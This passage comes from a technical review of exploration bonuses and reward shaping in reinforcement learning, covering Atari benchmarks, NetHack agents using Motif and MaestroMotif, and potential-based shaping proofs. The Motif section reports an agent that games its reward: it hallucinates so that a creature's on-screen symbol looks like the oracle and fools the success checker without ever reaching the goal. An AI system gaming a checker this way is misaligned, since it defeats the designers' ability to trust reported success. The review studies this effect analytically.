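The full version of the paper, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021), extends the comparison to 60 games. The table shows some of the larger differences after 50 million frames. CTS estimates how often the agent has seen similar screens and rewards rare ones. RND trains a network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network and rewards screens where the copy is poor. ICM is the prediction-error bonus with features trained to identify the agent's actions.

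| Game | No bonus | CTS | RND | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 553 | 2,550 | 2,790 | 1,161 |
| *Private Eye* | 128 | 949 | 320 | 12,156 |
| *Seaquest* | 4,916 | 19,228 | 5,037 | 3,331 |
| *Gravitar* | 1,148 | 636 | 991 | 951 |
| *Chopper Command* | 6,438 | 6,505 | 2,087 | 5,840 |
| *Robotank* | 62 | 5 | 62 | 61 |

At this stage, the agent with CTS scored lower than the agent without a bonus in 41 of the 60 games. The agent with RND scored lower in 26, higher in 33 and the same in one. Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Taïga and colleagues conclude that, after the full 200 million frames, the bonuses help in a few games and do roughly equal damage in others.

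They had originally chosen the mixing weights by performance in *Montezuma's Revenge*, which might favour too much exploration elsewhere. So they chose the weights again using five other games, most of them easier to explore. The best weight for CTS fell from 0.0005 to 0.0001, while the best weight for RND stayed at 0.00005. Scores improved on the five games used for tuning, but the overall picture did not change. Training for a billion frames didn't rescue the bonuses either. (Chen and colleagues later compared methods on 61 games, which the section on giving the extrinsic reward priority covers.)

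Distraction may explain this. Taïga and colleagues suggest that bonuses can do harm by "skewing the reward landscape". They also tested NoisyNets, which explores by adding random noise to the agent's network without changing the reward. It gave the most consistent improvements across the games, which fits their explanation.

The weights are so small, however, that the best policy should hardly change. The agent trains on extrinsic rewards clipped to at most 1, with a discount factor of 0.99. A CTS bonus of 1 at every step forever would add $0.0005/(1-0.99) = 0.05$ to the return, so a perfectly trained agent would give up at most 0.05 of discounted extrinsic return, by the limit on the loss. The bonus can exceed 1 on very unfamiliar screens, so perhaps it stayed high in *Robotank*. If it did not, the agent failed to learn a policy close to the best one for the summed reward. Burda and colleagues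 point out that a bonus makes learning harder because it keeps changing. We cannot tell from game scores alone which explanation is correct.

### Rewarding progress instead of surprise

Schmidhuber early on addressed the noisy television problem by rewarding an agent when its prediction errors shrink over time. An agent can get better at predicting a new room, but not at predicting random images. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) adapted this idea to large neural networks in a method called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM).

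LPM trains a model to predict the next observation and updates it at regular intervals. A second network, the error model, learns how large the prediction error was before the latest update. The intrinsic reward is

$$r^I_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\log e_{\text{before}}\big] - \log e_{\text{now}}$$

where $e$ is the mean squared error of the prediction. If an update cuts the error in a room from 0.4 to 0.1, the agent earns $\log 4$, or about 1.4. If the error on the television was 0.4 and is still 0.4, the agent earns nothing.

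The expectation matters because comparing the new error with that of a single earlier model can give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something. Hou and colleagues prove that, with the expectation, the reward is at least a constant multiple of the information gain, the measure that did well in the alarm example. Under a further condition, the reward is zero only when the information gain is zero. Their analysis assumes Gaussian noise that is independent across observations.

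Their clearest test of resistance to noise used a version of MountainCar, a simple driving task, with extrinsic rewards at three random points. In the noisy version, the agent could take an action that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The table shows the share of the range of positions and speeds that each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Intrinsic reward | Without noise | With noise |
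|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error on action-related features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

LPM lost the least from the noise, but several other rewards explored better without noise. Its six-point lead in the noisy version is also well within the uncertainty Hou and colleagues report, 14.6 points either way. A three-room maze with no extrinsic reward showed a similar pattern. LPM visited the most places when one wall displayed random pixels or when standing idle brought up random photographs, but another method was narrowly ahead without noise.

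Hou and colleagues also added LPM to the extrinsic reward in Atari games, where choosing to do nothing could replace the screen with a random photograph. LPM scored highest in four of six comparisons. In *Space Invaders*, this noise reduced LPM's score by 3.9% and reduced the score of EME, the best method without noise, to zero. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, LPM earned meaningful extrinsic reward within 20 million steps, while RND took 50 million.

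This is good evidence that an agent can have a bonus without being drawn to noise. But LPM rewards learning something irrelevant as much as learning something useful. A television playing a long film would keep an agent's attention until the agent could predict the film. The fading bonus in finish-or-wander showed that even a temporary distraction can greatly reduce the discounted extrinsic return.

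### Motif: a combination effect

The best-documented effect of summing the two rewards comes from the computer game *NetHack*, in which the player explores a dungeon that changes every game. The game describes events in short messages, such as "The door opens." *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used the language model Llama 2 to compare pairs of messages and choose the one that suggested better play. A reward network trained on these choices then supplied the intrinsic reward for a flat agent.

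Two adjustments limit distraction. The agent receives no reward for messages in the lower half of the ranking, and the reward for a message shrinks with the cube of the number of times it has appeared in the episode. Without the second adjustment, the agent got stuck in loops, trying to use objects that its available actions did not let it use.

#### When the sum helps

When the task was to maximise the game score, agents trained on Motif's reward alone scored higher than agents trained on the score alone. Agents trained on the sum of the two scored higher still. Agents trained only on the score rushed into the dungeon and met monsters they were too weak to fight. With Motif's reward, agents learned to survive and gain experience, and adding the extrinsic reward led them to use those skills to go deeper.

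Klissarov and colleagues also varied the weight on the extrinsic reward. The agent did best when this weight was about the same as the weight on the intrinsic reward. With a much larger extrinsic weight, its score fell to that of the agent trained on the score alone. So a lower λ led to a lower extrinsic return. The third section showed that this can't happen with a perfectly trained agent, so the intrinsic reward probably helped the agent learn.

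#### When the sum produces an exploit

In another task, the agent received an extrinsic reward of 50 for getting next to the oracle, a character who lives at least five levels down. The extrinsic weight was 10 and the intrinsic weight 0.1, which corresponds to λ = 0.01. Before discounting, one success added as much to the total reward as 5,000 messages with an intrinsic reward of 1.

In a post about the experiment, D'Oro, in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, lists the results:

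| Reward used in training | Success rate | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic only | 0% | learned nothing |
| Motif's reward only | 0% | explored and played cautiously |
| Sum of both | about 30% | satisfied the checker without going to the oracle |

The checker that awarded the extrinsic reward used only the on-screen map, counting a success whenever the oracle's symbol appeared next to the agent's. The agent learned to hallucinate temporarily, which makes the game show creatures with the wrong appearance, and to stay beside one until it looked like the oracle. The agent almost never left the first level of the dungeon.

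A reader of D'Oro's post objected that the oracle's appearance should come up too rarely to explain a 30% success rate. One of the paper's lead authors replied that the agent had found a way to change a creature's displayed appearance without game time passing, so the creature could not attack it.

D'Oro attributes the exploit to the agent's ability. The agent had to survive for thousands of steps before it could use the exploit, and it learned to do so from Motif's reward. The extrinsic reward then led it to use its skills on the checker. An agent trained on the extrinsic reward alone never survived that long. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because optimising the two rewards together leads to unacceptable behaviour even though each leads to acceptable behaviour alone.

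The flaw was in the extrinsic reward, although the name implies that neither reward was flawed. D'Oro acknowledges that the agent trained on the extrinsic reward alone behaved acceptably only because it was incompetent. A better learning algorithm might find the same exploit without any intrinsic reward. Adding Motif's reward raised the extrinsic return $J_E$, so the designer's loss was negative by the measure used in this report, but the extrinsic reward did not express what the designer wanted.

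Klissarov and colleagues tested a corrected checker that no longer counted successes during hallucination. The agent trained on the sum still learned to find the real oracle, though less often. Correcting the checker is a more direct remedy than changing λ.

#### The effect of rewording the prompt

The intrinsic reward still influenced which solution the agent found. Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to the language model while keeping nearly the same meaning, for example by asking it to comment on uncertainty and calling the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions". Agents trained on the resulting summed reward went down through the dungeon to look for the oracle, as intended, even with the original checker.

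A designer could hardly have predicted this from the two prompts. The wording changed the language model's preferences, which changed the intrinsic reward, which in turn changed what the agent learned to do first. When the task was to maximise the score, rewording made no significant difference, perhaps because many kinds of play can earn a good score. The experiment compared only one other prompt with the original, so it shows that the behaviour is sensitive to wording but not how often an exploit would appear.

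### From Motif to hierarchical agents

Some of the same researchers later built hierarchical agents for *NetHack*. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) starts with descriptions of five skills, such as finding the stairs down or trading with shopkeepers. A language model's preferences supply a separate reward for each skill, and the lower level trains on these rewards alone. The upper level is a program that chooses among the skills, and it doesn't learn from reward. Another language model writes this program and can write a new one for each task without further training.

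MaestroMotif outperformed earlier methods, including some trained on the same tasks, at reaching places, interacting with characters and completing tasks with several parts. It avoids the incentive behind the oracle exploit because neither level trains on a task checker. The program can still reflect a misreading of the task, and a skill can exploit a flaw in its reward.

Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, return to summing the rewards but let the meta-controller choose the weights. Their agent, HBS, has five reward functions, one each for revealing the map, returning to a higher level of the dungeon, improving armour, eating and gaining experience. The meta-controller also decides how long to keep each set of weights, from 1 to 128 steps, while the lower level tries to maximise the weighted sum. The meta-controller trains only on the task reward,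 which is for revealing the map.

Matthews and colleagues deliberately mix rewards. They point out that mixing just two can produce behaviour that neither would produce alone, so a few rewards can give the meta-controller many skills to choose from. They compared HBS with SOL, a hierarchical agent that can follow only one of the rewards at a time, and with a flat agent trained on a fixed sum of the rewards. Each agent trained for 40 billion steps, with five runs.

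HBS learned more slowly at first but overtook both after about 5 billion steps and finished with the highest task reward. With more of the five rewards available, HBS generally improved while SOL got worse. Changing how far ahead the meta-controller looked made little difference, so Matthews and colleagues attribute the improvement to better exploration rather than long-term planning.

Here the meta-controller chooses the mixing weight, so the designer doesn't have to fix it in advance. The meta-controller can learn from the task reward to stop using a mixture that distracts the lower level, but the task reward also rewards it for keeping a mixture that exploits a flaw in that reward. Matthews and colleagues considered this when choosing a task reward, and rejected the game score because an agent can raise it without limit by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters.

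### What flat agents can show about a meta-controller

Neither HBS nor MaestroMotif includes a bonus in the upper level's own reward, so neither shows what happens as λ rises at that level. Hafner and colleagues came closer with Director, but they tried only two weights for the manager's bonus, 0 and 0.1, which is too few to show at what weight the bonus stops helping and starts to distract the manager.

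Two findings from the flat experiments should carry over to hierarchical agents. A bonus for prediction error rewards noise regardless of which level receives it, so a meta-controller with such a bonus would be rewarded for choosing subgoals near a noisy television if the controller could reach them. A flaw in the extrinsic reward also remains a flaw when a meta-controller trains on it.

The size of the effect is much harder to transfer from flat agents to hierarchical ones. A flat agent can turn towards the television at any step, while a meta-controller commits to a subgoal for several steps. This commitment could keep the agent from being distracted on the way to a useful subgoal, or keep it in front of the television for longer. The same bonus can also help one level and hurt the other, as it did in Director's large maze. A flat agent's score with a bonus combines both effects.

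A hierarchical agent may show combination effects even when its rewards are not summed. In the oracle task, one reward supplied the ability and the other supplied the incentive. A hierarchical agent could divide these between its levels. Its controller could learn survival skills from an intrinsic reward, and its meta-controller, with λ at zero, could learn from the extrinsic reward how to use those skills on a faulty checker. Keeping the rewards separate, as h-DQN does, stops a bonus from distracting the meta-controller but would not prevent this kind of exploit.

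An experimenter could measure distraction at the meta-controller directly by training a controller, holding it fixed, and training meta-controllers with several values of λ. Recording the extrinsic return and the bonus separately would show whether the agent was trading one for the other. Repeating the experiment with a controller that keeps learning would show how much of any benefit came from better skills.

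## Can an intrinsic reward be built so that it leaves the best policy unchanged?

An intrinsic reward leaves the best policy unchanged if every policy collects the same total of it, because the mixture then ranks policies exactly as the extrinsic reward does, however large the designer makes λ. Potential-based shaping meets this condition by giving the agent credit for entering a promising state and taking the credit back when it leaves. Most novelty bonuses do not have this form, so researchers have looked for ways to convert them. Nearly all the experiments used flat agents, and applying the idea to a hierarchy makes a new kind of mistake possible.

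### Why the potentials cancel

A potential Φ gives each state a number, which might be higher the closer the state is to the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can add the reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to any Markov decision process without changing which policies are best. To see why, add up the discounted shaping reward over the first $T$ steps:

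$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \cdots + \big[\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential in between cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the agent can't influence where it starts. So $J_I$ is the same for every policy, and the upper bound on the designer's loss, $\lambda[J_I(\pi^*_\lambda) - J_I(\pi^*_E)]$, is zero.

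The same sum applies from any state, so $Q^\pi(s,a)$ shifts by $-\Phi(s)$ for every policy. Near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal, as Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the theorem. This guarantee is much stronger than that of keeping λ small, which can preserve the best policy but still rank the others wrongly.

In Klassen's example, a bicycle moves along a row of four positions, with no discounting. Each move along the row has a reward of −1, and a final move from the last position reaches a goal with a reward of 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a move forward and back earns 2 − 1 = 1, so the best policy is to go back and forth forever. If the designer instead gives the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, each move forward still adds 3, but each move back subtracts 3. A round trip then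 earns −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping reward without the potential-based form changes the best policy in some environment. A designer who knows nothing about the environment's transitions and rewards can therefore guarantee an unchanged best policy only by using that form.

The proof needs an extra condition when episodes end. The shaped return of an $N$-step episode includes the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, and the agent can often influence where the episode ends. Take the earlier choice between finishing for 10 and leaving for 4, with a discount of 0.95. If the state after leaving has a potential of 10 and all others have 0, leaving earns 4 + 9.5 = 13.5, more than the 10 for finishing. Grześ solved this in 2017 by setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode.

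A good potential resembles the value function. If Φ equals the best achievable value of each state, the shaped value of every state is zero and the agent can choose well by looking one step ahead. Designers rarely know those values, but a rough guess can help. Ng and colleagues tried this on a grid where the agent must collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential rises with each flag, and the state records which flags the agent has, so it can't collect the same one twice. This is a safe way to reward subgoals, unlike the bonuses in the third section, which an agent could collect repeatedly by looping.

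### Why novelty bonuses fall outside the theorem

Ng and colleagues' potential depends only on the state and never changes, whereas a novelty bonus depends on what the agent has done before. In the fading version of finish-or-wander, the same decision earned 2 the first time and 0.5 the sixteenth. RND's bonus also changes, because it depends on a neural network that trains throughout the agent's life. Neither bonus is a fixed function of the transition, so neither is a difference of such potentials.

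Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, dealt with part of the problem by letting the potential change over time:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t),$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are the times at which the agent is in $s$ and $s'$. The terms still cancel, provided that the agent gives back exactly the potential it was credited with. Suppose a room has a potential of 5 when the agent enters, and the potential falls to 3 while the agent is there. On leaving, the agent must lose 5. If it loses only 3, it keeps a profit of about 2, and it may learn to visit rooms for the profit.

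This lets a designer use novelty as a potential, but it doesn't convert an existing bonus.

### Paying the bonus back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a conversion that works for most bonuses. Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), pays the bonus $F_n$ as usual until the last step of the episode. On that step, the agent receives

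$$-\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\gamma^{\,n-(N-1)}F_n$$

instead of a bonus. The last step has a discount of $\gamma^{N-1}$, so the discounted repayment exactly cancels the discounted bonuses.

PBIM has two conditions. First, a bonus must not depend on actions the agent takes later. Count-based bonuses and RND satisfy this, but empowerment generally does not. Second, episodes must end. In finish-or-wander without a time limit, an agent that wandered forever would never lose the bonuses it had collected.

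A later paper by Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, lets the designer choose when the agent repays. In generalised reward matching (GRM), the agent repays every bonus exactly once, at the time it receives it or later. The simplest version has a fixed delay of $D$ steps:

$$F'_t = F_t - \gamma^{-D}F_{t-D},$$

with anything still owed falling due at the end of the episode. A delay of 0 cancels the bonus immediately, and a delay longer than the episode gives PBIM. Forbes and colleagues prove that GRM covers every potential-based reward that meets their condition for preserving the best policies.

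A short delay would also deal with endless wandering. With a constant bonus of 0.5, a discount of 0.95 and a delay of one decision, the agent receives 0.5 at the first decision and about −0.026 at each later one. Over an endless run, the discounted sum of these rewards is zero.

The delay between the bonus and the penalty that cancels it matters because the bonus is supposed to guide an agent that doesn't yet know where the reward is. If the penalty comes quickly, the agent may learn that the bonus is worthless before it finds the goal. With a long delay, the agent follows the bonus for longer, but then has to connect a large penalty with things it did long ago.

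#### DoorKey and Cliff Walking

Forbes and colleagues tested both methods in DoorKey, a small grid where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal for a reward of 1. The bonus was α divided by the number of times the agent had visited its current state that episode. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the ordinary bonus encourages idling, because an idle step lowers the discounted reward by at most 0.005, while the bonus for staying put is larger than that until the fifth visit.

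The table shows the average number of steps per episode at the end of training. Lower is better, and episodes stop after 640 steps. "Normalised" versions subtract the average bonus from each bonus the agent receives.

| Reward | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic only | 35.9 | 634.8 | 634.8 |
| Ordinary bonus | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 37.1 | 635.9 | 634.7 |
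| PBIM, normalised | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| GRM, delay 1 | 36.2 | 634.5 | 35.7 |
| GRM, delay 1, normalised | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |
| GRM, delay 10 | 37.4 | 37.6 | 37.6 |

With the higher discount factor, the agent needed a bonus to find the goal. With the ordinary bonus, it took about 60 steps to get there, although about 36 were enough. GRM with a delay of 10 removed nearly all of the extra steps.

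PBIM without normalisation has the same theoretical guarantee but failed completely in two of the three settings. According to Forbes and colleagues, it failed because the agent receives small positive bonuses throughout the episode and a large penalty at the end, so at first it learns that the places where episodes end, including the goal, are bad. Normalisation makes both the bonuses and the final penalty average zero.

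Each figure seems to come from a single training run with 16 copies of the environment, so the smaller differences between methods may not appear in repeat runs. The gap between 37 and 60 steps is harder to dismiss, because it appears in both settings where the bonus often rewards delay.

Cliff Walking tests whether the methods protect an agent from a bonus it doesn't need. The agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 per step and 100 for falling, and gains 100 at the goal. The best route takes 13 steps and scores 88. Forbes and colleagues used RND with a large weight and made its network learn very slowly so that the bonus would not fade on its own.

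In the first paper, the agents with RND and unnormalised PBIM never learned to reach the goal, while the agent with normalised PBIM matched the one with no bonus. In the second paper, Q-learning without a bonus found the best route in about 500 episodes. With RND, it took around 4,000 episodes to reach similar rewards and still settled on a longer route. Both versions of GRM with a delay of 1 consistently settled on the best route.

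### Correcting the bonus only when it would change a decision

These methods make the total bonus independent of what the agent does, which is a stricter condition than a designer needs. A bonus can favour some actions over others and still leave the best policy unchanged, as long as the extrinsically best action still ranks highest once the bonus is added.

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, use this freedom in a method called ADOPS. The agent keeps separate estimates of extrinsic and intrinsic value, as Director's manager does. Write $V_E$ and $V_I$ for the two values of the current state under the present policy, and $Q_E$ for the extrinsic value of the action taken. ADOPS compares the bonus $F$ with a threshold:

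$$c = V_E - Q_E + V_I - \gamma V_I(s').$$

A bonus of $c$ would make the action as good as the current policy on the combined reward. If the action is extrinsically worse than the policy ($Q_E < V_E$), ADOPS lowers any bonus of $c$ or more to just under $c$. Otherwise, it raises any bonus below $c$ to $c$. It does not change other bonuses.

In finish-or-wander, suppose the agent's policy is to finish at once, for an extrinsic return of 10. Wandering once first would reduce that return to 9.5, so $c$ is 0.5. With λ = 3, the raw bonus is 1.5, but ADOPS cuts it to just under 0.5, so finishing at once remains better.

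If the agent has already learned to wander forever, then at λ = 3 its intrinsic value is 30 and its extrinsic value is 0. ADOPS gives it 20 for finishing, which brings the total for finishing to 30, so finishing and wandering tie. Forbes and colleagues' proof therefore has to assume that training never settles on an "unstable" policy, meaning one that differs in a single action from a policy that is strictly better under any mixture of the two policies. Wandering is unstable because finishing is better for an agent that finishes even occasionally.

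ADOPS does not contradict Ng and colleagues' converse, which concerns rewards that must leave the best policy unchanged in every environment. ADOPS uses value estimates for the current environment only. If those estimates are wrong, it may correct the wrong bonuses.

#### *Montezuma's Revenge*

Forbes and colleagues compared the methods in *Montezuma's Revenge*, with RND as the bonus. The agent trained with PBIM stopped learning almost immediately and never earned any extrinsic reward. PBIM offsets an early bonus with a penalty at the end of the episode, and over $N$ steps that penalty grows as $1/\gamma^{N-1}$. With a discount of 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start would lead to a penalty of at most about 1.6 in Cliff Walking, which has a limit of 50 steps, but about 23,000 in an episode of 1,000 steps.

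GRM did best with a delay of 1, but still scored significantly lower than plain RND. Forbes and colleagues also tried PIES, which steadily reduces the weight on the bonus to zero, here by the middle of training. The agent did well at first, but got rapidly worse as the weight approached zero and never recovered.

All three versions of ADOPS beat PIES and GRM, but only one beat plain RND by a statistically significant margin ($p = 0.038$, with 20 runs each). That version, ADOPES, starts with no correction and phases it in during training, because the value estimates are poor early on. The most successful agent therefore had the full correction only at the end. These results are encouraging for ADOPS, but the evidence is modest because it comes from one game and one kind of bonus.

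### Shaping the agent's knowledge

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, take a different route. They treat everything the agent has observed so far, its history $h$, as part of the state. The technical name for this is a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP. A potential can then depend on what the agent knows as well as where it is:

$$F = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1}).$$

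For example, $\phi$ could be the number of different places the agent has visited.

They prove two results. The first concerns meta-learning, where an outer algorithm trains an inner agent to learn new tasks quickly. The objective is the inner agent's extrinsic return while it learns. Shaping of this form never changes which learning strategy is best, and it is the only form that guarantees this for every set of tasks.

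The second result concerns ordinary reinforcement learning, where the designer cares about the final policy. It requires a potential that is bounded and never decreases. Over one episode, the potentials cancel except for the final one, which a policy can still raise by discovering something new. Because the potential has an upper limit and never falls, it can't keep rising by much. If it runs from 0 to 100, for example, it can rise by 1 or more at most 100 times. Eventually, no policy can gain more than a small amount this way, so any policy that maximises the shaped reward is close to the best under the extrinsic reward. This guarantee doesn't apply early in training, when a policy may still be able to raise the potential by a large amount.

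#### Bandits

The meta-learning test by Lidayan and colleagues uses two slot machines, one paying out 90% of the time and the other 10%. The inner agent has ten pulls and isn't told which machine is which. Without shaping, the outer algorithm started with inner agents that switched machines too often, and it improved them slowly. When the researchers used the number of pulls of the first machine to pay out as a shaping potential, the outer algorithm found good strategies faster and still reached the best one.

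When the same number was given directly as a bonus, the inner agents stuck with the first machine that gave a reward, even if it was the bad one, and never reached the best result.

#### Mountain Car

In Mountain Car, a weak car starts in a valley and must rock back and forth to reach a flag on a hill. It loses 1 per step, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues compared three ways of rewarding the car for moving away from the bottom, with ten runs each:

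| Added reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Displacement from the bottom | the car learned to avoid the flag and keep collecting the bonus |
| Current displacement as a potential | the best policy was unchanged, but learning did not improve |
| Largest displacement so far as a potential | the car learned to reach the flag sooner |

The middle row is the classic method. It may have failed because the car has to roll back to build up speed, and each roll back costs it the credit it has just earned. The largest displacement so far never falls, so rolling back costs nothing. (They smoothed this figure, because the car sometimes gets further by luck before it can do so reliably.)

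Surprise bonuses go up and down, so a designer has to rework them first. Lidayan and colleagues suggest splitting a curiosity bonus into two potentials. One is the error of a fixed prediction model, which attracts the agent to unfamiliar states. The other is the best accuracy a continually learning model has reached on a fixed set of examples, which the agent can't raise forever by watching a noisy television.

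They also criticise PBIM for subtracting the accumulated intrinsic reward at the end of each episode. They argue that the agent should keep this reward, because what it learned in one episode is still useful in the next.

### How the methods fit together

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes a reward that varies because the agent moves from one that varies because the reward function's parameters change during training. A bonus for displacement varies in the first way, and RND's bonus varies in both. The classic theorem covers only the first kind of variation. The other methods handle rewards that change during training, but each has its own requirements.

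| Method | What the shaping may depend on | Main conditions | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues | the state | fixed potential, zero at the end of an episode | the ranking of all policies |
| Devlin and Kudenko | the state and the time | the agent gives back the same potential it received | the best policies |
| PBIM and GRM | what the agent has done so far | episodes end, and bonuses ignore later actions | the best policies |
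| ADOPS | anything | accurate values, and training that settles only on stable policies | the best policies |
| Lidayan and colleagues | everything observed in training | bounded potential that never decreases | nearly the best policies, eventually |

### Shaping in a hierarchy

The classic theorem extends directly to a meta-controller, with one adjustment. If an option lasts $k$ steps, the shaping reward for choosing it should be

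$$\gamma^k\,\Phi(s_{t+k}) - \Phi(s_t),$$

so that its discounting matches the meta-controller's. If a designer wrote γ instead of $\gamma^k$, the potentials would no longer cancel. With γ = 0.99 and ten-step options, the meta-controller would keep about 0.086 every time it entered a state with a potential of 1. In h-DQN, which discounts once per goal, a single γ would be correct.

Gao and Toni (2015), in *Potential Based Reward Shaping for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, added potential-based shaping to MAXQ, Dietterich's method for learning a hierarchy of subtasks. They prove that their algorithm, PBRS-MAXQ-0, converges under certain conditions. In their experiments, it learned significantly better than the unshaped version when the potentials were good guides, and could converge even when they were misleading.

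The end-of-episode condition matters more with subtasks, because each subtask is like a short episode and may end in several places. A potential left over at the end of a subtask acts as a pseudo-reward for ending there. In Dietterich's two-door maze, potentials equal to the true values of the two exits would have the same effect as the pseudo-rewards that repaired it, and the robot would choose the better door. The leftover potential therefore changes the subtask's best policy, in this case in a way the designer would welcome, but poor potentials could also send the robot through the wrong door.

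### What happens when the subgoal changes?

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, apply potential-based shaping to an agent with a language model as its upper level. The model writes a list of subgoals, such as picking up a key, and a controller pursues them one at a time. The model also scores, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal $g$. The potential $\Phi(s,g)$ is that score times a constant, and the controller receives

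$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',g) - \Phi(s,g)$$

on top of the extrinsic reward. Hounwanou and colleagues argue that the best policy is preserved however wrong the scores are.

That is true while the subgoal stays the same. But both terms use the old subgoal $g$. If the agent then switches to $g'$, its next reward subtracts $\Phi(s',g')$, which may be different from the $\Phi(s',g)$ it has just received. Each switch therefore leaves a remainder of

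$$\gamma\big[\Phi(s',g) - \Phi(s',g')\big].$$

This is the mistake that Devlin and Kudenko's rule prevents. The agent receives one potential and gives back another.

#### A counterexample

This counterexample is original to this report. An agent starts in state $s_0$, and its only move leads to $s_1$. From there it can exit for a reward of 1 or return to $s_0$ for a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9. The subgoal is $g_1$ in $s_0$ and $g_2$ in $s_1$. The potential $\Phi(s_1,g_1)$ is 1, and all other potentials are 0.

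- **Moving to $s_1$** earns $0.9 \times \Phi(s_1,g_1) - \Phi(s_0,g_1) = 0.9$.
- **Returning to $s_0$** earns $0.9 \times \Phi(s_0,g_2) - \Phi(s_1,g_2) = 0$.
- **Exiting** earns the extrinsic reward of 1 and no shaping reward.

If the agent goes to $s_1$ and exits, its shaped return is $0.9 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.8$. If it goes back and forth forever, it earns 0.9 every second step:

$$\frac{0.9}{1-0.9^2} \approx 4.74.$$

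Looping has the higher total return, although its extrinsic return is 0 and exiting is worth 0.9. Looping is better whenever $\Phi(s_1,g_1)$ exceeds about 0.23, not just when it is as high as 1, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the threshold falls to about 0.02.

The remedy is to evaluate the next state under the new subgoal:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',g') - \Phi(s,g).$$

Moving to $s_1$ then earns $0.9 \times \Phi(s_1,g_2) - \Phi(s_0,g_1) = 0$, and exiting is again the best policy. The pair $(s,g)$ now acts as the state, so Ng and colleagues' proof applies without change.

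#### Does the counterexample fit the paper?

The counterexample meets the conditions of the paper's proposition, which covers any bounded potential and any rule that chooses subgoals based on the state and the current subgoal. Its rule depends only on the state.

The paper's algorithm is less exposed to this loop. It also uses the old subgoal in both terms, but it moves through the list of subgoals in one direction, so the agent can't go back to $g_1$ just by returning to $s_0$. The loop can occur only if the list repeats a subgoal or a new plan brings an old one back. The algorithm does make new plans, at regular intervals and when the agent takes too long over a subgoal. Without repeats or new plans, the remainders can still change which of two routes the agent chooses, but they can't add up without limit.

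Hounwanou and colleagues checked their proposition on an example with three states, and the best policy stayed the same under all four potentials they tried. The subgoal never changes in this example, so it could not have revealed the remainder that such a change leaves. It does show the other remainder, which arises at the end of an episode. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the best return falls from 0.9 to 0.71, whereas full cancellation would lower it to −0.1. The difference of 0.81 is the discounted potential of the final state, which they did not set to zero. With a potential of −20 everywhere, the best policy in the same example would be never to finish, which would return 19, compared with 4.7 for finishing. The language model's scores can't be negative, but the proposition allows any bounded potential.

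They have not yet tested the shaping on a learning agent. In their trial on a version of DoorKey, they switched it off because scoring every state would have taken too long. The program that checked for completed subgoals also never recorded one, because the language model's wording didn't match the phrases the program looked for.

The corrected formula can penalize the agent for completing a subgoal. Suppose the score is 0.9 just before the agent completes a subgoal, and the score for the next subgoal starts at 0. The agent receives −0.9 for succeeding. This doesn't change the best policy, but it could easily discourage a controller from completing subgoals while it is still learning. A potential that also counts completed subgoals, as in the grid with flags, would avoid the penalty, because completing the subgoal would raise the potential from 0.9 to 1.

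The remainder would matter more if the meta-controller also learned from the shaped reward. The meta-controller could then gain reward by repeatedly choosing nearly complete subgoals and collecting the remainder each time.

### What the guarantee costs

All these proofs concern the policy an agent would reach with perfect training. Bahrpeyma writes that the guarantees need further conditions when an agent uses neural networks with replay memories, learned value estimates or reward normalisation.

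A replay memory mixes transitions from different times. If the potential has changed in between, the agent may learn about entering a room from a transition stored with the old potential and about leaving it from one stored with the new potential. The shaping rewards for entering and leaving then no longer cancel. Recalculating the shaping reward from the current potential each time the agent reuses a transition would keep them consistent.

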